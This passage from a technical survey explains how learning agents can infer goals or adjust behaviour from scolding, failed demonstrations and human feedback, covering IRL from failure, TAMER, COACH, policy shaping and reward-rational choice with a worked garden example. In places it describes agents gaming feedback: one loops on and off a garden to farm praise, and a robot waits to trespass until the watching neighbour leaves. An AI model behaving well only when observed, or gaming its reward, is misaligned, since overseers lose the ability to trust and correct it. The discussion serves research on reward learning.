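| All steps bad | 1.5% |

Labelling the whole walk bad is much worse than ignoring the scolding, which left the penalty at 41%. The walker's first step, up onto the path, is what somebody protecting the garden would do, so labelling it bad is strong evidence that the garden doesn't matter. The 19% results if the neighbour shouts one step late and the learner attaches the shout to whatever the walker is doing then.

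Cui and Niekum tested their method on 100 random eight-by-eight grids at each of several levels of complexity. The learner chose the trajectories whose labels it expected to change its beliefs most. Labelling all eight steps of a trajectory took about two cuts on average. After 12 rounds the learner did about as well as one that queried the expert for the best action in eight separate states per round. It also needed less labelling effort, assuming a cut takes as much work as demonstrating one action. The labels came from a program with access to the true reward, so the results don't show how well people can place the cuts. Cui and Niekum left a study with human critics to future work.

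Dividing the task beforehand also helps narrow down the fault. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) have a person name the intermediate states that the agent must reach, such as the point where a car has to turn before parking. The agent tries each part, and the person demonstrates only the parts it fails. Each failure then belongs to one part of the task, which is enough if the parts are short. The paper combines this method with a neural network version of IRL from failure.

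Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, assign blame by the clock. They assume that a failed run ends in a trap state, from which the goal is out of reach whatever the agent does, as when a robot pushes an object off the table. The later a state comes in a failed run, the more likely it is to lie inside the trap. For step t of a run of T steps, their weight is

w(t) = 1 − (1 − (eᵍᵗ − 1)/(eᵍᵀ − 1))ᵗ

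where g sets how steeply the weight climbs. A neural network learns to predict +w(t) for states in successful runs and −w(t) for states in failed ones, and its output serves as the reward.

This worked well on tasks with traps. In the harder of two mazes with traps, the method's average return was 201, against 114 for the best of six alternatives. It was ahead in seven of the eight environments, though by a very small margin in one, and level with maximum entropy IRL in the eighth. The agent began with only successful demonstrations and collected its own failures as it practised. Leaving out either the successes or the failures slowed learning and slightly lowered the final score. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) also uses failed runs to make up for scarce rewards, by training a classifier to measure how much the agent's behaviour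 differs from those runs.

The timing assumption is wrong for the garden, because stepping on a flower bed doesn't make everything after it worse, as falling into a trap does. With g = 1, the four steps of the scolded walk get blame of 0.03, 0.22, 0.73 and 1. The second step is the one into the garden, but the last step, arriving home, gets the most blame. If the data also contain one walk along the path, the two labels for the house average to zero, and the learner no longer has a reason to go there.

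### Steering away from recorded behaviour

A learner that can't practise at all has to work from recordings. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, give it a small good pile, a small bad pile and a large unlabelled one. Let d be the distribution of state-action pairs that the learner's policy visits, and d_G and d_B the distributions in the good and bad piles. The learner minimises

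KL(d ‖ d_G) − b · KL(d ‖ d_B)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and b is the weight on avoiding the bad pile. Subtracting a distance usually makes this kind of problem hard, because a learner can run away from something in many directions and get stuck in a poor solution. Writing out the logarithms shows when that danger disappears:

(1 − b) Σ d log d − Σ d log d_G + b Σ d log d_B

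The last two terms are linear in d. The first is convex as long as b is at most 1, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Bad examples can therefore be weighted as heavily as good ones, but no more heavily. Hoang and colleagues report that their method consistently did better than earlier ones on standard benchmarks.

At b = 1 the first term vanishes, and the learner receives a reward of log(d_G/d_B) for each state-action pair. A pair that is equally frequent in both piles earns log 1 = 0. In the garden this includes the final step to the house, so a bad pile of demonstrations by people who got home by the wrong route cancels the reward for getting home. A smaller b gives the good pile more weight than the bad one.

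Without good demonstrations, the learner can only move away from the bad ones. *UNIQ* (2024) takes this approach when expert demonstrations are missing or too few, maximising the distance between the learner's policy and the undesirable one. It gives the example of medical treatment, where the records may include decisions that harmed patients. Distance alone is a weak guide. In the garden example, the learner trod on more flowers, which made its walk different from the scolded one but worse.

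Bad examples can be informative on a task with one clear goal. *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) turns demonstrations into a map of where the demonstrator spent time, adding the good ones and subtracting the bad ones. A controller then spends its time in the same proportions as the map. The demonstrations came from 24 novices trying to swing a pole upright on a simulated cart and keep it there. The good ones were each person's best attempts from the last set of trials, and the bad ones were failures from the first set. Controllers built from both kept the pole up significantly longer than the novices had in their best attempts, and performed about as well as an expert. Controllers built from good demonstrations alone did about as well as the novices or somewhat better. A controller built by subtracting just three failed demonstrations from a uniform map also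 succeeded, though not very well.

An attempt counted as a failure only if the pole never came close to upright at low speed. The failed attempts included almost no time at the goal, so subtracting them removed nothing the learner needed. Punished behaviour is rarely like this, because people usually break rules while pursuing an ordinary goal.

### How bad, and compared with what

The methods so far sort behaviour into good and bad, but imperfect demonstrators often fall somewhere between. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead have someone declare, for each demonstrator, an upper bound ε on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within its declared bound. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set, and it never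 removes a true reward if the bounds are correct.

This approach can recover a good reward even when nobody demonstrates the whole task well. Kim and colleagues simulated a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew one shortcut. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under it, so a perfect score is zero. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this error dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With the maximum entropy method, used for comparison, it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method kept giving high rewards to what the demonstrators did most often. In a second test, they trained a small language model on demonstrations by agents who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one about 75% of the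 time. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

A scolding gives the opposite kind of bound. If each garden tile carries a penalty of c, the scolded walk falls short of the best by exactly c. A learner told that the shortfall is at most 1 can infer that c is at most 1, which limits how much the garden can matter. The scolding instead suggests a minimum, since the walk was at least bad enough to prompt it. Kim and colleagues' approach can't handle such a minimum as it stands. The shortfall is a convex function of the reward, so the rewards that keep it below a limit form a convex set that a linear program can search, but the rewards that push it above a limit generally don't form a convex set.

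Comparing the scolded walk with a particular better one avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues allow extra constraints on the performance gap between two demonstrators when information about that gap is available. If the walk along the path is better than the scolded walk by at least δ, then c is at least δ, which is a linear constraint. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2019) also uses linear inequalities, derived from the conditions under which a policy is optimal, to include failed demonstrations in Bayesian IRL.

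Ranking methods learn from many such comparisons without needing to know the size of the gap. They usually assume that people prefer trajectory A to trajectory B with probability

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

which is also a common model for training language models on paired preferences. For the path against the scolded walk, this is 0.88 with a penalty of 2 and 0.5 with none, so one comparison raises the probability of a penalty from 50% to 64%. This is the same figure as for labelling only the step into the garden, since the steps that the two walks share cancel out. Kim and colleagues object that rankings are no use when demonstrators are equally good at different things. They also construct cases in which a ranking method's reward stays wrong by a fixed amount even though the demonstrations, taken together, come as close to optimal as one likes.

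The larger difficulty with a scolding is working out what the punished behaviour should be compared with. A neighbour who objects to someone walking through her garden may not say what she would have accepted, although using the path is an obvious guess. The alternative is harder to guess when a delivery driver is shouted at for blocking the road, because it could be parking round the corner, coming back later or not taking the job.

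### Failing at a task and doing something disapproved of

These methods treat failure and disapproval as interchangeable, but the scolded man succeeded in getting home by a shortest route. When a task has clear goal states, Li and colleagues count a run as successful if it ends in one, so his walk would count as a success and the garden tile would earn a positive reward. If another man kept to the path but had to stop halfway with a twisted ankle, his walk would count as a failure, though nobody would scold him for it.

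Outcomes can show that a task failed, but disapproval depends on somebody's standards, and people often need to express it precisely because the behaviour worked. If cutting across a neighbour's garden regularly left people stranded, the neighbour would not need to object. Outcome-based labels are therefore least useful for acts that benefit the person who does them and harm someone else, which is where disapproval is most needed.

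The experiments provide little evidence about labels of disapproval, because the labels came from elsewhere:

| Work | What counted as bad | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Shiarlis and colleagues | Behaviour serving a different reward; deliberately rude driving | The researchers, when they generated the data |
| Cui and Niekum | Actions that were not optimal | A program that knew the true reward |
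| Kalinowska and colleagues | Attempts that never got the pole steadily upright | A threshold on angle and speed |
| Li and colleagues | Runs that missed the goal or scored too low | The environment and a chosen threshold |

The rude robot drives come closest to disapproved behaviour, but no bystander reacted to them. The driver knew the norms and broke them on request. All four sources also labelled behaviour consistently, while the neighbour can only scold what she sees. Suppose the man takes his usual route through the garden ten times, and the neighbour sees and scolds him on five of those walks. If the other five go into the good pile because nobody objected, both piles average one garden tile per walk. IRL from failure then matches the good pile's average of one tile, and its weight on failures is (1 − 1)/λ = 0, so the five scoldings have no effect. To avoid this, the learner would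 have to know when she was watching.

Grouping all the punished walks together also loses the information about who complained. Suppose a second neighbour lives beside the path and scolds everyone who passes her window. The group now contains walks through the garden and walks along the path, and the learner can't tell that two people with opposite complaints objected to them. It will fit a single reward that describes neither person's wishes. Cui and Niekum's model has a related problem, since it uses one reward function for both the demonstrations and the critic's labels. That is reasonable when an expert corrects a robot doing the expert's own task. In the garden example, a learner meant to infer the first neighbour's wishes should use that neighbour's scolding as evidence and leave out the man's choice of route.

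The severity of a punishment is easier to restore. Shiarlis and colleagues use a single λ for all the bad demonstrations, and Hoang and colleagues use a single b, so a frown counts as much as a fine. Kalinowska and colleagues give each demonstration its own weight, which can reflect its quality, although in their experiments they used it only to correct for length. A designer could give a walk that drew a fine a larger negative weight than one that drew a frown. The designer would still have to decide how much more a fine should count, and whether a louder shout means that the garden matters more or that the neighbour is in a bad mood.

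The reason for a punishment is harder to record in a label. The neighbour may have shouted because the bulbs were just coming up, or because he hadn't asked to cross her garden. The walk gets the same label either way. By July the bulbs have died back, so the first complaint no longer applies, but the second still does unless he has asked her. A learner that has only the label will treat the two cases alike.

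## The view that punishment should train behaviour directly

A neighbour who scolds a man for treading on her garden mainly wants him to stop, and he can stop without working out why she minded. Some methods for training machines rely on this. The learner acts for itself rather than watching the man, the neighbour scolds it directly, and each scolding changes what it is likely to do next. Nobody has to demonstrate the task or infer the reward function behind the scolding.

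If a delivery robot takes the man's place on the three-by-three grid, the neighbour can scold it, praise it or do nothing. The robot needs a rule for turning the neighbour's reaction into a change of behaviour, so its designer still has to decide what a scolding means.

### Scolding as a cost

The simplest rule adds the reaction to the reward that the robot already gets from its environment:

r′ = r + F

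Here r is the environment's reward, such as a bonus for delivering a parcel, and F is the sanction, which is negative for a scolding and positive for praise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the total.

This can go badly wrong. If the robot loses 1 point for driving onto the garden and gains 2 for coming back off, because the neighbour is pleased to see it leave, it gains 1 point on every round trip. It may then drive on and off the grass all day instead of delivering parcels. The bonuses in potential-based shaping would cancel out over a round trip, but people don't balance their praise and scolding like that. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues ran into this problem in *Policy Shaping*, using a small version of the video game Frogger. Crossing the road earned 500 points, but when feedback was patchy or unreliable, the agent could get stuck in an infinite loop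 if each "right" or "wrong" counted for more than one point.

People also use the signal for other purposes. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that many volunteers rewarded a simulated kitchen robot for what they wanted it to do next. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main theoretical contribution of research on human feedback is to recognise that such feedback is not a reward in the technical sense.

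### Scolding as a sample of the trainer's reactions

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The robot ignores any reward from the environment and learns to predict how the trainer will react to each action. In the simplest version, it keeps a separate prediction Ĥ(s,a) for each action a in each state s. When a reaction h arrives, it corrects the prediction:

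Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + η·(h − Ĥ(s,a))

where η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The robot then takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose all predictions start at 0, a scolding counts as −1 and η is 0.5. One scolding lowers the prediction for driving onto the central tile to −0.5. Next time the robot stays on the path, which still has a prediction of 0.

A TAMER agent considers only the trainer's immediate reaction to an action, not the sum of future reactions. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already considered where the action will lead, so her reaction is a direct label on it. This also makes learning easier, because the agent doesn't have to work out which of its many past actions led to a reward at the end of the task.

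Training behaviour directly still has to allow for the trainer's reaction time. For fast tasks, Knox and Stone spread each reaction over recent actions in proportion to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. In one experiment, they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If our robot moves once every 0.3 seconds and the neighbour's shout arrives just as a move ends, that move gets a quarter of the blame and the one before it gets three quarters. This reduces the problem of the shout that came one step late.

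Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers, at least a quarter of whom couldn't program. After two practice runs, the trainers' agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. None of the published methods they listed for comparison had cleared more than five lines by then. With more training, however, some of those methods did far better than TAMER, and one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. The trainers could praise as well as scold, so the result doesn't show how much the scolding contributed.

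### Scolding as a comparison with the robot's habits

Trainers often change their standards as the learner improves. In an online experiment, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people praised or punished the same step by a virtual dog depending on how well it had behaved before. They therefore proposed that feedback reflects the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

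A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from state s.

Suppose the neighbour loses 2 for every garden tile the robot crosses, and a whole walk counts as one action. If the robot usually crosses two garden tiles, its usual walk is worth −4 to her. A walk that crosses only one tile is worth −2, so it has an advantage of 2 and she praises the robot. Once the robot takes that route every time, the advantage is 0 and she says nothing. If the robot later learns to keep to the path, the one-tile walk has an advantage of −2 and she scolds the robot for taking it.

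Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the reaction to adjust the policy itself:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, f is the reaction, and α is the learning rate. Moving θ in the direction of the last term makes the action more likely, so a scolding, with f = −1, moves θ the opposite way. Suppose the robot chooses between the garden and the path with the usual exponential formula, starting from equal probabilities. With α = 1, one scolding lowers the probability of the garden from 50% to 27%, and a second lowers it to 8%.

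If the reactions match the advantage, this process converges to a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves the same for a variant of COACH. However, the trainer would need to know the learner's policy to match the advantage exactly, and in practice she has to estimate it from what she sees.

COACH and TAMER can respond to the same feedback in opposite ways. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added up to a large value. When the robot later stayed still and received one ordinary reward, its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for moving forward, and it drove off. In COACH, any scolding makes an action less likely, but in TAMER a mild scolding of −1 raises the prediction for an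 action if a severe one has already lowered it to −5, even though the neighbour is still objecting.

In tests on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would work for an ordinary user.

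### Scolding as evidence that the action was wrong

Griffith and colleagues proposed a fourth reading, which they call policy shaping. The trainer knows the right action and labels what the agent does "right" or "wrong", but the label that reaches the agent is correct only with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the agent started with even odds, the probability that the action is right is

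C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose the neighbour is correct 90% of the time. After one scolding, Δ is −1, and there is a 10% chance that the action was right after all. After three scoldings it is 0.1³ / (0.1³ + 0.9³), or about 0.1%. The less reliable the trainer, the less each scolding counts:

| How often the trainer is correct | Chance the action was right after one scolding | After two | After three |
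|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 35% |

These figures assume that the trainer's errors are independent. If the neighbour is mistaken about where her garden ends, she will scold the robot every time it crosses the disputed strip, and three scoldings will be no more informative than one.

The robot may also have learned something from its own experience, and Griffith and colleagues combine the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose its deliveries so far suggest an 80% chance that cutting across the garden is the best action and a 20% chance that the path is. One scolding from the 90% trainer changes this to

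(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Three scoldings lower it to about 0.5%. The designer only has to decide how reliable the trainer is, not how many points a scolding is worth.

Griffith and colleagues used a program as the trainer to test their algorithm, Advise. They scored each method by how much it improved on learning without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in a small version of Pac-Man, while adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.54. In Frogger, the scores were 0.45 and 0.11. The algorithm needs a reasonable estimate of the trainer's reliability. When the trainer was correct 80% of the time but the agent assumed 55%, it learned hardly any faster than without feedback. Overestimating reliability sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can lead to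 worse behaviour when feedback is rare.

### After the trainer leaves

Few trainers can watch an agent indefinitely, so Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, wanted agents to keep improving after their trainers left. This meant learning a model that could stand in for the trainers. They used recordings of 50 people who had trained agents in three visual games, for five minutes in one game and ten in each of the others. During training, the agents had added the trainers' live scores to the games' own rewards.

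Very similar behaviour often received different scores, which Ji and Chen attribute partly to shifting expectations. They therefore compared scores only within windows of about five seconds, each containing ten scores and so 45 possible pairs. Scores that differed by less than 5% of the full range counted as ties. They trained a model of each trainer on these pairs, using the formula that ranking methods use to compare trajectories. A second version combined all the trainers' models by a kind of vote.

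In all three games, agents trained with Ji and Chen's approach did better than agents whose model predicted the raw scores. In the more complex games, the voting version also beat agents trained on a detailed reward function written by experts. But the voting version's model of the trainers is a learned reward function, and the agent needs one whenever no trainer is there to react.

Studies in this field rarely involve as many as 50 people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on anyone but themselves. In the paper's own study, eight participants rated recorded behaviour. With those ratings, its method learned significantly faster than the alternatives in both tasks (p < 0.006).

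### Correction where the learner goes wrong

A trainer doesn't have to be able to do the task. Knox and Stone point out that some robots have too many moving parts for a person to control, and that flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert. Someone who can't control either machine may still be able to tell when it is doing badly.

Feedback also covers the states the learner visits. Demonstrations gave no evidence about the compost heap, but if the robot drives into it, a single scolding from the 90% trainer lowers the chance that this was acceptable from 50% to 10%. The trainer only has to recognise the mistake when it happens, not foresee it.

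### Misbehaving in order to learn

The robot had to drive into the compost heap to learn that it shouldn't. TAMER depends on such mistakes, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback tries another only after a scolding has lowered that prediction. If three of its four options are bad, it may have to try all three. This is tolerable when the mistake is driving into a compost heap, but the method is no use for teaching a robot not to stab people, the example Arnold and colleagues give.

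Demonstrations can reduce the number of mistakes. The robot first learns a route from someone who keeps to the path, and the neighbour then corrects any remaining mistakes. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues describe an earlier method, IRL-TAMER, which learns from demonstrations and then refines the result with TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest starting COACH the same way.

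Hsiung and colleagues mix instruction and scoring throughout training. At each step, a simulated teacher either names the correct action, in effect a one-step demonstration, or scores the agent's action. The agent adjusts its reward function to make the named actions more likely and the badly scored actions less likely. On a grid with a goal and forbidden rooms, more instruction tended to reduce violations, while more scoring tended to help the agent reach the goal. The best compromise was about 70% instruction and 30% scoring, although the exact mix made only a modest difference.

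A teacher who judged actions against the agent's current habits, as COACH assumes, did worse with this agent. When the agent weighted future rewards heavily, it reached the goal but often entered forbidden rooms. When it gave them little weight, it stayed out of the rooms but hardly ever reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the teacher, who was judging long-term consequences, and the agent, which treated each score as a judgement of its latest action.

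Hybrids like these still leave the robot to make the mistakes the demonstrations didn't cover. For the most dangerous mistakes, the trainer would have to work in a simulator or intervene before the robot completes the action.

### Behaving only when someone is watching

A learner may also learn to avoid the punisher instead of the punished act, like the learner that buys the trinket only while a guard is there. If the designer simply subtracts reward for each scolding, a robot that saves battery power by cutting across the garden will wait to cross until the neighbour has left her window.

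This objection is weaker against TAMER and COACH, in which silence leaves the learner unchanged, so the robot doesn't treat silence after an unseen trespass as approval. In policy shaping, the robot keeps a record of the scoldings, but its own experience of saving battery power also affects its choices. The designer can also leave the neighbour's presence out of the robot's inputs, so that what it learns while she is watching applies when she isn't. That works only if no other input, such as her car in the drive, reveals whether she is there.

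Another reply is to have the agent sanction itself, since it is always present when it acts. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) simulates a society of agents that gather, eat and share berries. After each action, an agent checks whether the group's total well-being, the position of its worst-off member and the equality of shares have improved or worsened. Each check produces a sanction, and the agent adds the average of these sanctions to its ordinary reward. Compared with a society of purely selfish agents, these agents gathered more in total (78.64 berries against 69.12) and left the worst-off member with more (2.81 against 2.06). Inequality was also lower, at 0.37 against 0.43 on the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares.

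Woodgate and Ajmeri describe these results as preliminary. The agents also learned nothing from anyone else's disapproval, because the researchers had chosen the standards in advance. A robot with a built-in penalty for driving on gardens would not need the neighbour to scold it, but whoever added the penalty would need to know already that she minds.

### Moving to a different garden

If the robot has learned a separate reaction for every tile and the garden moves, it will avoid the old flower bed and drive over the new one. Predicting reactions from a tile's features, such as whether it is part of a garden, helps with this. A robot that has learned to expect a scolding on any garden tile will recognise the new bed. Similarly, Knox and Stone's Tetris agents predicted reactions from features of the board, so they could handle positions that no trainer had commented on.

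Designers can go further and write the standard down. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) expresses norms in abstract terms such as "buyer", "pays" and "goods", and specifies what each term refers to in a particular shop. A program checks the robot's behaviour against the norms and rewards or penalises it. The same norms can be applied in another shop once someone specifies what the terms refer to there, but someone has to know the norms beforehand.

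Recognising a flower bed isn't always enough to choose a route. Suppose the robot reaches a fork in a new place, where both roads begin on the path but one later crosses a single garden tile and the other crosses three. A TAMER agent predicts the same immediate reaction to both, so it has no basis for choosing. It would need to add up the reactions it expects along each road. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes a version of TAMER that does this by using the neighbour's predicted reactions as a reward function. The robot can then plan the route it expects to draw the fewest scoldings, but it still doesn't know why she objects, so it can't tell when her scoldings stop applying.

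## The view that punishing is itself a choice that reveals a goal

The neighbour could have said nothing, so presumably she scolded the man because she preferred what she expected to happen next. A learner can interpret her choice the same way it interprets the man's choice of route. On this view, the inference behind IRL applies to scoldings as well as demonstrations, since both are behaviour to be explained.

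### Feedback as a choice between behaviours

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalized this view in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* by treating each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. Sometimes the person sees the options, as when a robot shows two routes and asks which is better. Often the options are implicit, as when someone presses an off switch but could have left it alone.

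A reward function scores trajectories, not button presses or shouts. The learner therefore needs a grounding function ψ, which says what behaviour each option stands for. The person is then assumed to choose noisily rationally:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is a candidate reward function, the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option, as α did in Bayesian IRL. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. The learner then applies Bayes' theorem as before. When β is very large, each choice becomes a constraint that the behaviour it stands for must be at least as good as every alternative.

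In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, and each option is interpreted as the trajectory itself. This again gives Ziebart and colleagues' formula. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories being compared.

A physical correction needs more interpretation. Suppose a delivery robot plans to go up, right, up, right, and the neighbour pushes it from the central tile to the top-left corner. Her options are all the pushes she could have given at that moment. Jeon and colleagues interpret each push as the trajectory that passes through the new position, keeps the same start and end, and otherwise stays close to the robot's plan. Her push therefore stands for the route along the path. She could also have left the robot where it was or pushed it to the bottom-right corner, which stands for a route through three garden tiles.

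A person with an off switch can press it, which represents the robot stopping where it is, or do nothing, which represents the robot completing its planned route. If the neighbour switches the robot off just before it enters the garden, she gives up the delivery, which we can suppose is worth 2 to her.

With even odds between no garden penalty and a penalty of 2 per tile, and β = 1, the four kinds of feedback have these effects:

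| What the neighbour does | Her options | Probability of a garden penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the path | Six routes | 84% |
| Says the path is better than the scolded walk | Two routes | 64% |
| Pushes the robot from the centre to the top-left corner | Three positions | 73% |
| Switches the robot off before it enters the garden | Stop or continue | 81% |

The first three choices represent the same route along the path. They differ as evidence because she turned down five alternatives in the demonstration, two in the correction and one in the comparison. The off switch is informative because she gave up a delivery she wanted. If the delivery were worth only 1 to her, the figure would drop to 73%.

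### Simulated people with several ways to teach

Because every kind of feedback uses the same formula, a learner can combine several kinds by multiplying their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues tried this in simulation with a robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A designer's rough reward function worked in two training environments, but it left many candidate rewards that led to bad behavior in two others. After the learner received one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right movement in all four environments.

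They also let a learner choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The learner used eight 25-by-25 grids, four for training and four for testing, and they averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were most useful at the start, and comparisons were better for refining the reward later. With both, the learner learned a better reward than with demonstrations alone and needed fewer rounds than with comparisons alone.

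When people can choose how to give feedback, their choice is informative. In another simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava, and a simulated person could either correct its route or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the sensible choice. A learner that took account of the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the off switch. In a second layout, the person corrected the robot even though they could have switched it off, which showed that reaching the goal mattered.

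This extra inference can mislead the learner. When the simulated person picked the method at random but the learner assumed a deliberate choice, the learner's beliefs became substantially wrong and it chose worse routes. When the person chose with at least moderate care, misjudging the degree of care did little harm. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a learner should not assume a deliberate choice if the person seems bad at choosing between methods.

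None of these simulations included a punishment, although Jeon and colleagues worked out a formula for one. In their formula, the person either rewards or punishes the robot, where reward stands for what the robot did and punishment for what the person had expected it to do. They based this on MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge behaviour against their expectations.

If the learner thinks the neighbour expected the robot to use the path, it infers from her punishing the robot for crossing one garden tile that she prefers the path, and the probability of a penalty rises to 64%. If it thinks she expected a route through two garden tiles, it infers from the same punishment that she prefers two tiles to one, and the probability falls to 19%. The learner therefore has to know what she expected, which she may never have shown.

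### Scolding or saying nothing

Jeon and colleagues' formula for punishment doesn't include silence as an option or count the effort of scolding. A simple calculation can include both.

Suppose the man will cross one garden tile again tomorrow unless the neighbour scolds him, and that a scolding will keep him on the path. If she says nothing, she loses the garden penalty c. If she scolds him, she avoids that loss but pays a cost of 1, because she has to get up and have an unpleasant conversation. Her gain from scolding is therefore c − 1. With β = 2.2, which gives round numbers, the probability that she scolds him is

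P(scold | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2(c − 1)))

This is 0.9 if the penalty is 2 and 0.1 if it is 0. For a learner that started with even odds, one scolding raises the probability of a garden penalty to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

This uses only the neighbour's behaviour. If the learner also treats the man's route as a noisy demonstration of the same reward, the result is

(0.9 × 0.115) / (0.9 × 0.115 + 0.1 × 0.167) ≈ 86%

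Given the same walk, a standard IRL learner assigned a probability of 41%. Both learners treat the walk the same way, so the difference comes entirely from modelling the reaction. If the goal is to learn what the neighbour wants, 90% is the better estimate, because the man may have been pursuing his own wishes.

The cost of scolding affects how much the learner can infer from it:

| What scolding costs her | Chance she scolds if the penalty is 2 | Chance she scolds if there is no penalty | Probability of a penalty after one scolding |
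|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 99% | 50% | 66% |
| −1 (she enjoys it) | 99.9% | 90% | 53% |

Someone who has to go out in the rain to complain probably cares about the garden, but if she enjoys complaining, her scolding is almost no evidence that she does. The designer can therefore treat a frown and a fine differently without deciding in advance how many points each is worth, but still has to estimate how burdensome each is to the person who gives it.

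The inference also depends on how likely she thinks a scolding is to work. If she gives it only a 10% chance, her gain with a penalty of 2 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so she would rarely scold. One scolding then raises the probability of a penalty to only 60%, because it is hard to explain as an attempt to protect the garden.

The learner can also treat silence as evidence. If the neighbour sees the man on the grass and says nothing, the probability of a penalty falls from 50% to 10%. If the learner knows only that she is at her window half the time, the probability falls to 37%, because she may have missed him. In the example of the ten identical walks, she saw and scolded only five, and the scoldings had no effect on IRL from failure. A learner that allows for her absences would put the probability of a penalty above 99.9% from her reactions alone, if each reaction is independent.

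### The neighbour as a second player

So far, the learner has modelled the neighbour's choice separately from the man's. A Markov game puts both in one model. It extends a Markov decision process to several agents, each with its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on all their actions. The neighbour's scolding is then an action by another player. Multi-agent IRL tries to infer every player's reward function, so the learner doesn't have to represent the man's wishes and the neighbour's with a single function.

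In a game with several players, each player's best action depends on what the others do. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies what a learner can infer from a Nash equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing their behaviour alone. In the paper's example, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both always hunt the stag, the learner can conclude that neither would do better by switching to the hare while the other kept hunting the stag. It learns nothing about what they would get if both hunted hares, so that payoff could be any number.

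A successful threat creates the same difficulty in the garden example. If the man keeps to the path because he expects a scolding, the neighbour has no reason to scold him, so the data contain no scoldings. A learner can't distinguish this from a case where nobody cares about the garden and the man happens to like the path.

Noisy behaviour helps, because it includes some trespasses and some reactions to them. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore also consider players who choose noisily, each allowing for the other's noise. In that case, the learner can recover a player's reward for an action a only as an average over what the other player does:

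Σ ν(b|s)·R(s,a,b) = λ log μ(a|s) + Zₐ

The sum runs over the other player's actions b. μ and ν are the two players' policies, λ sets how noisy the first player is, and Zₐ accounts for the value of what happens later. If the neighbour and the man act at the same moment, the learner recovers only her average gain from scolding, without separating the times he was on the grass from the times he wasn't. Recording his position in the state before she reacts avoids this problem.

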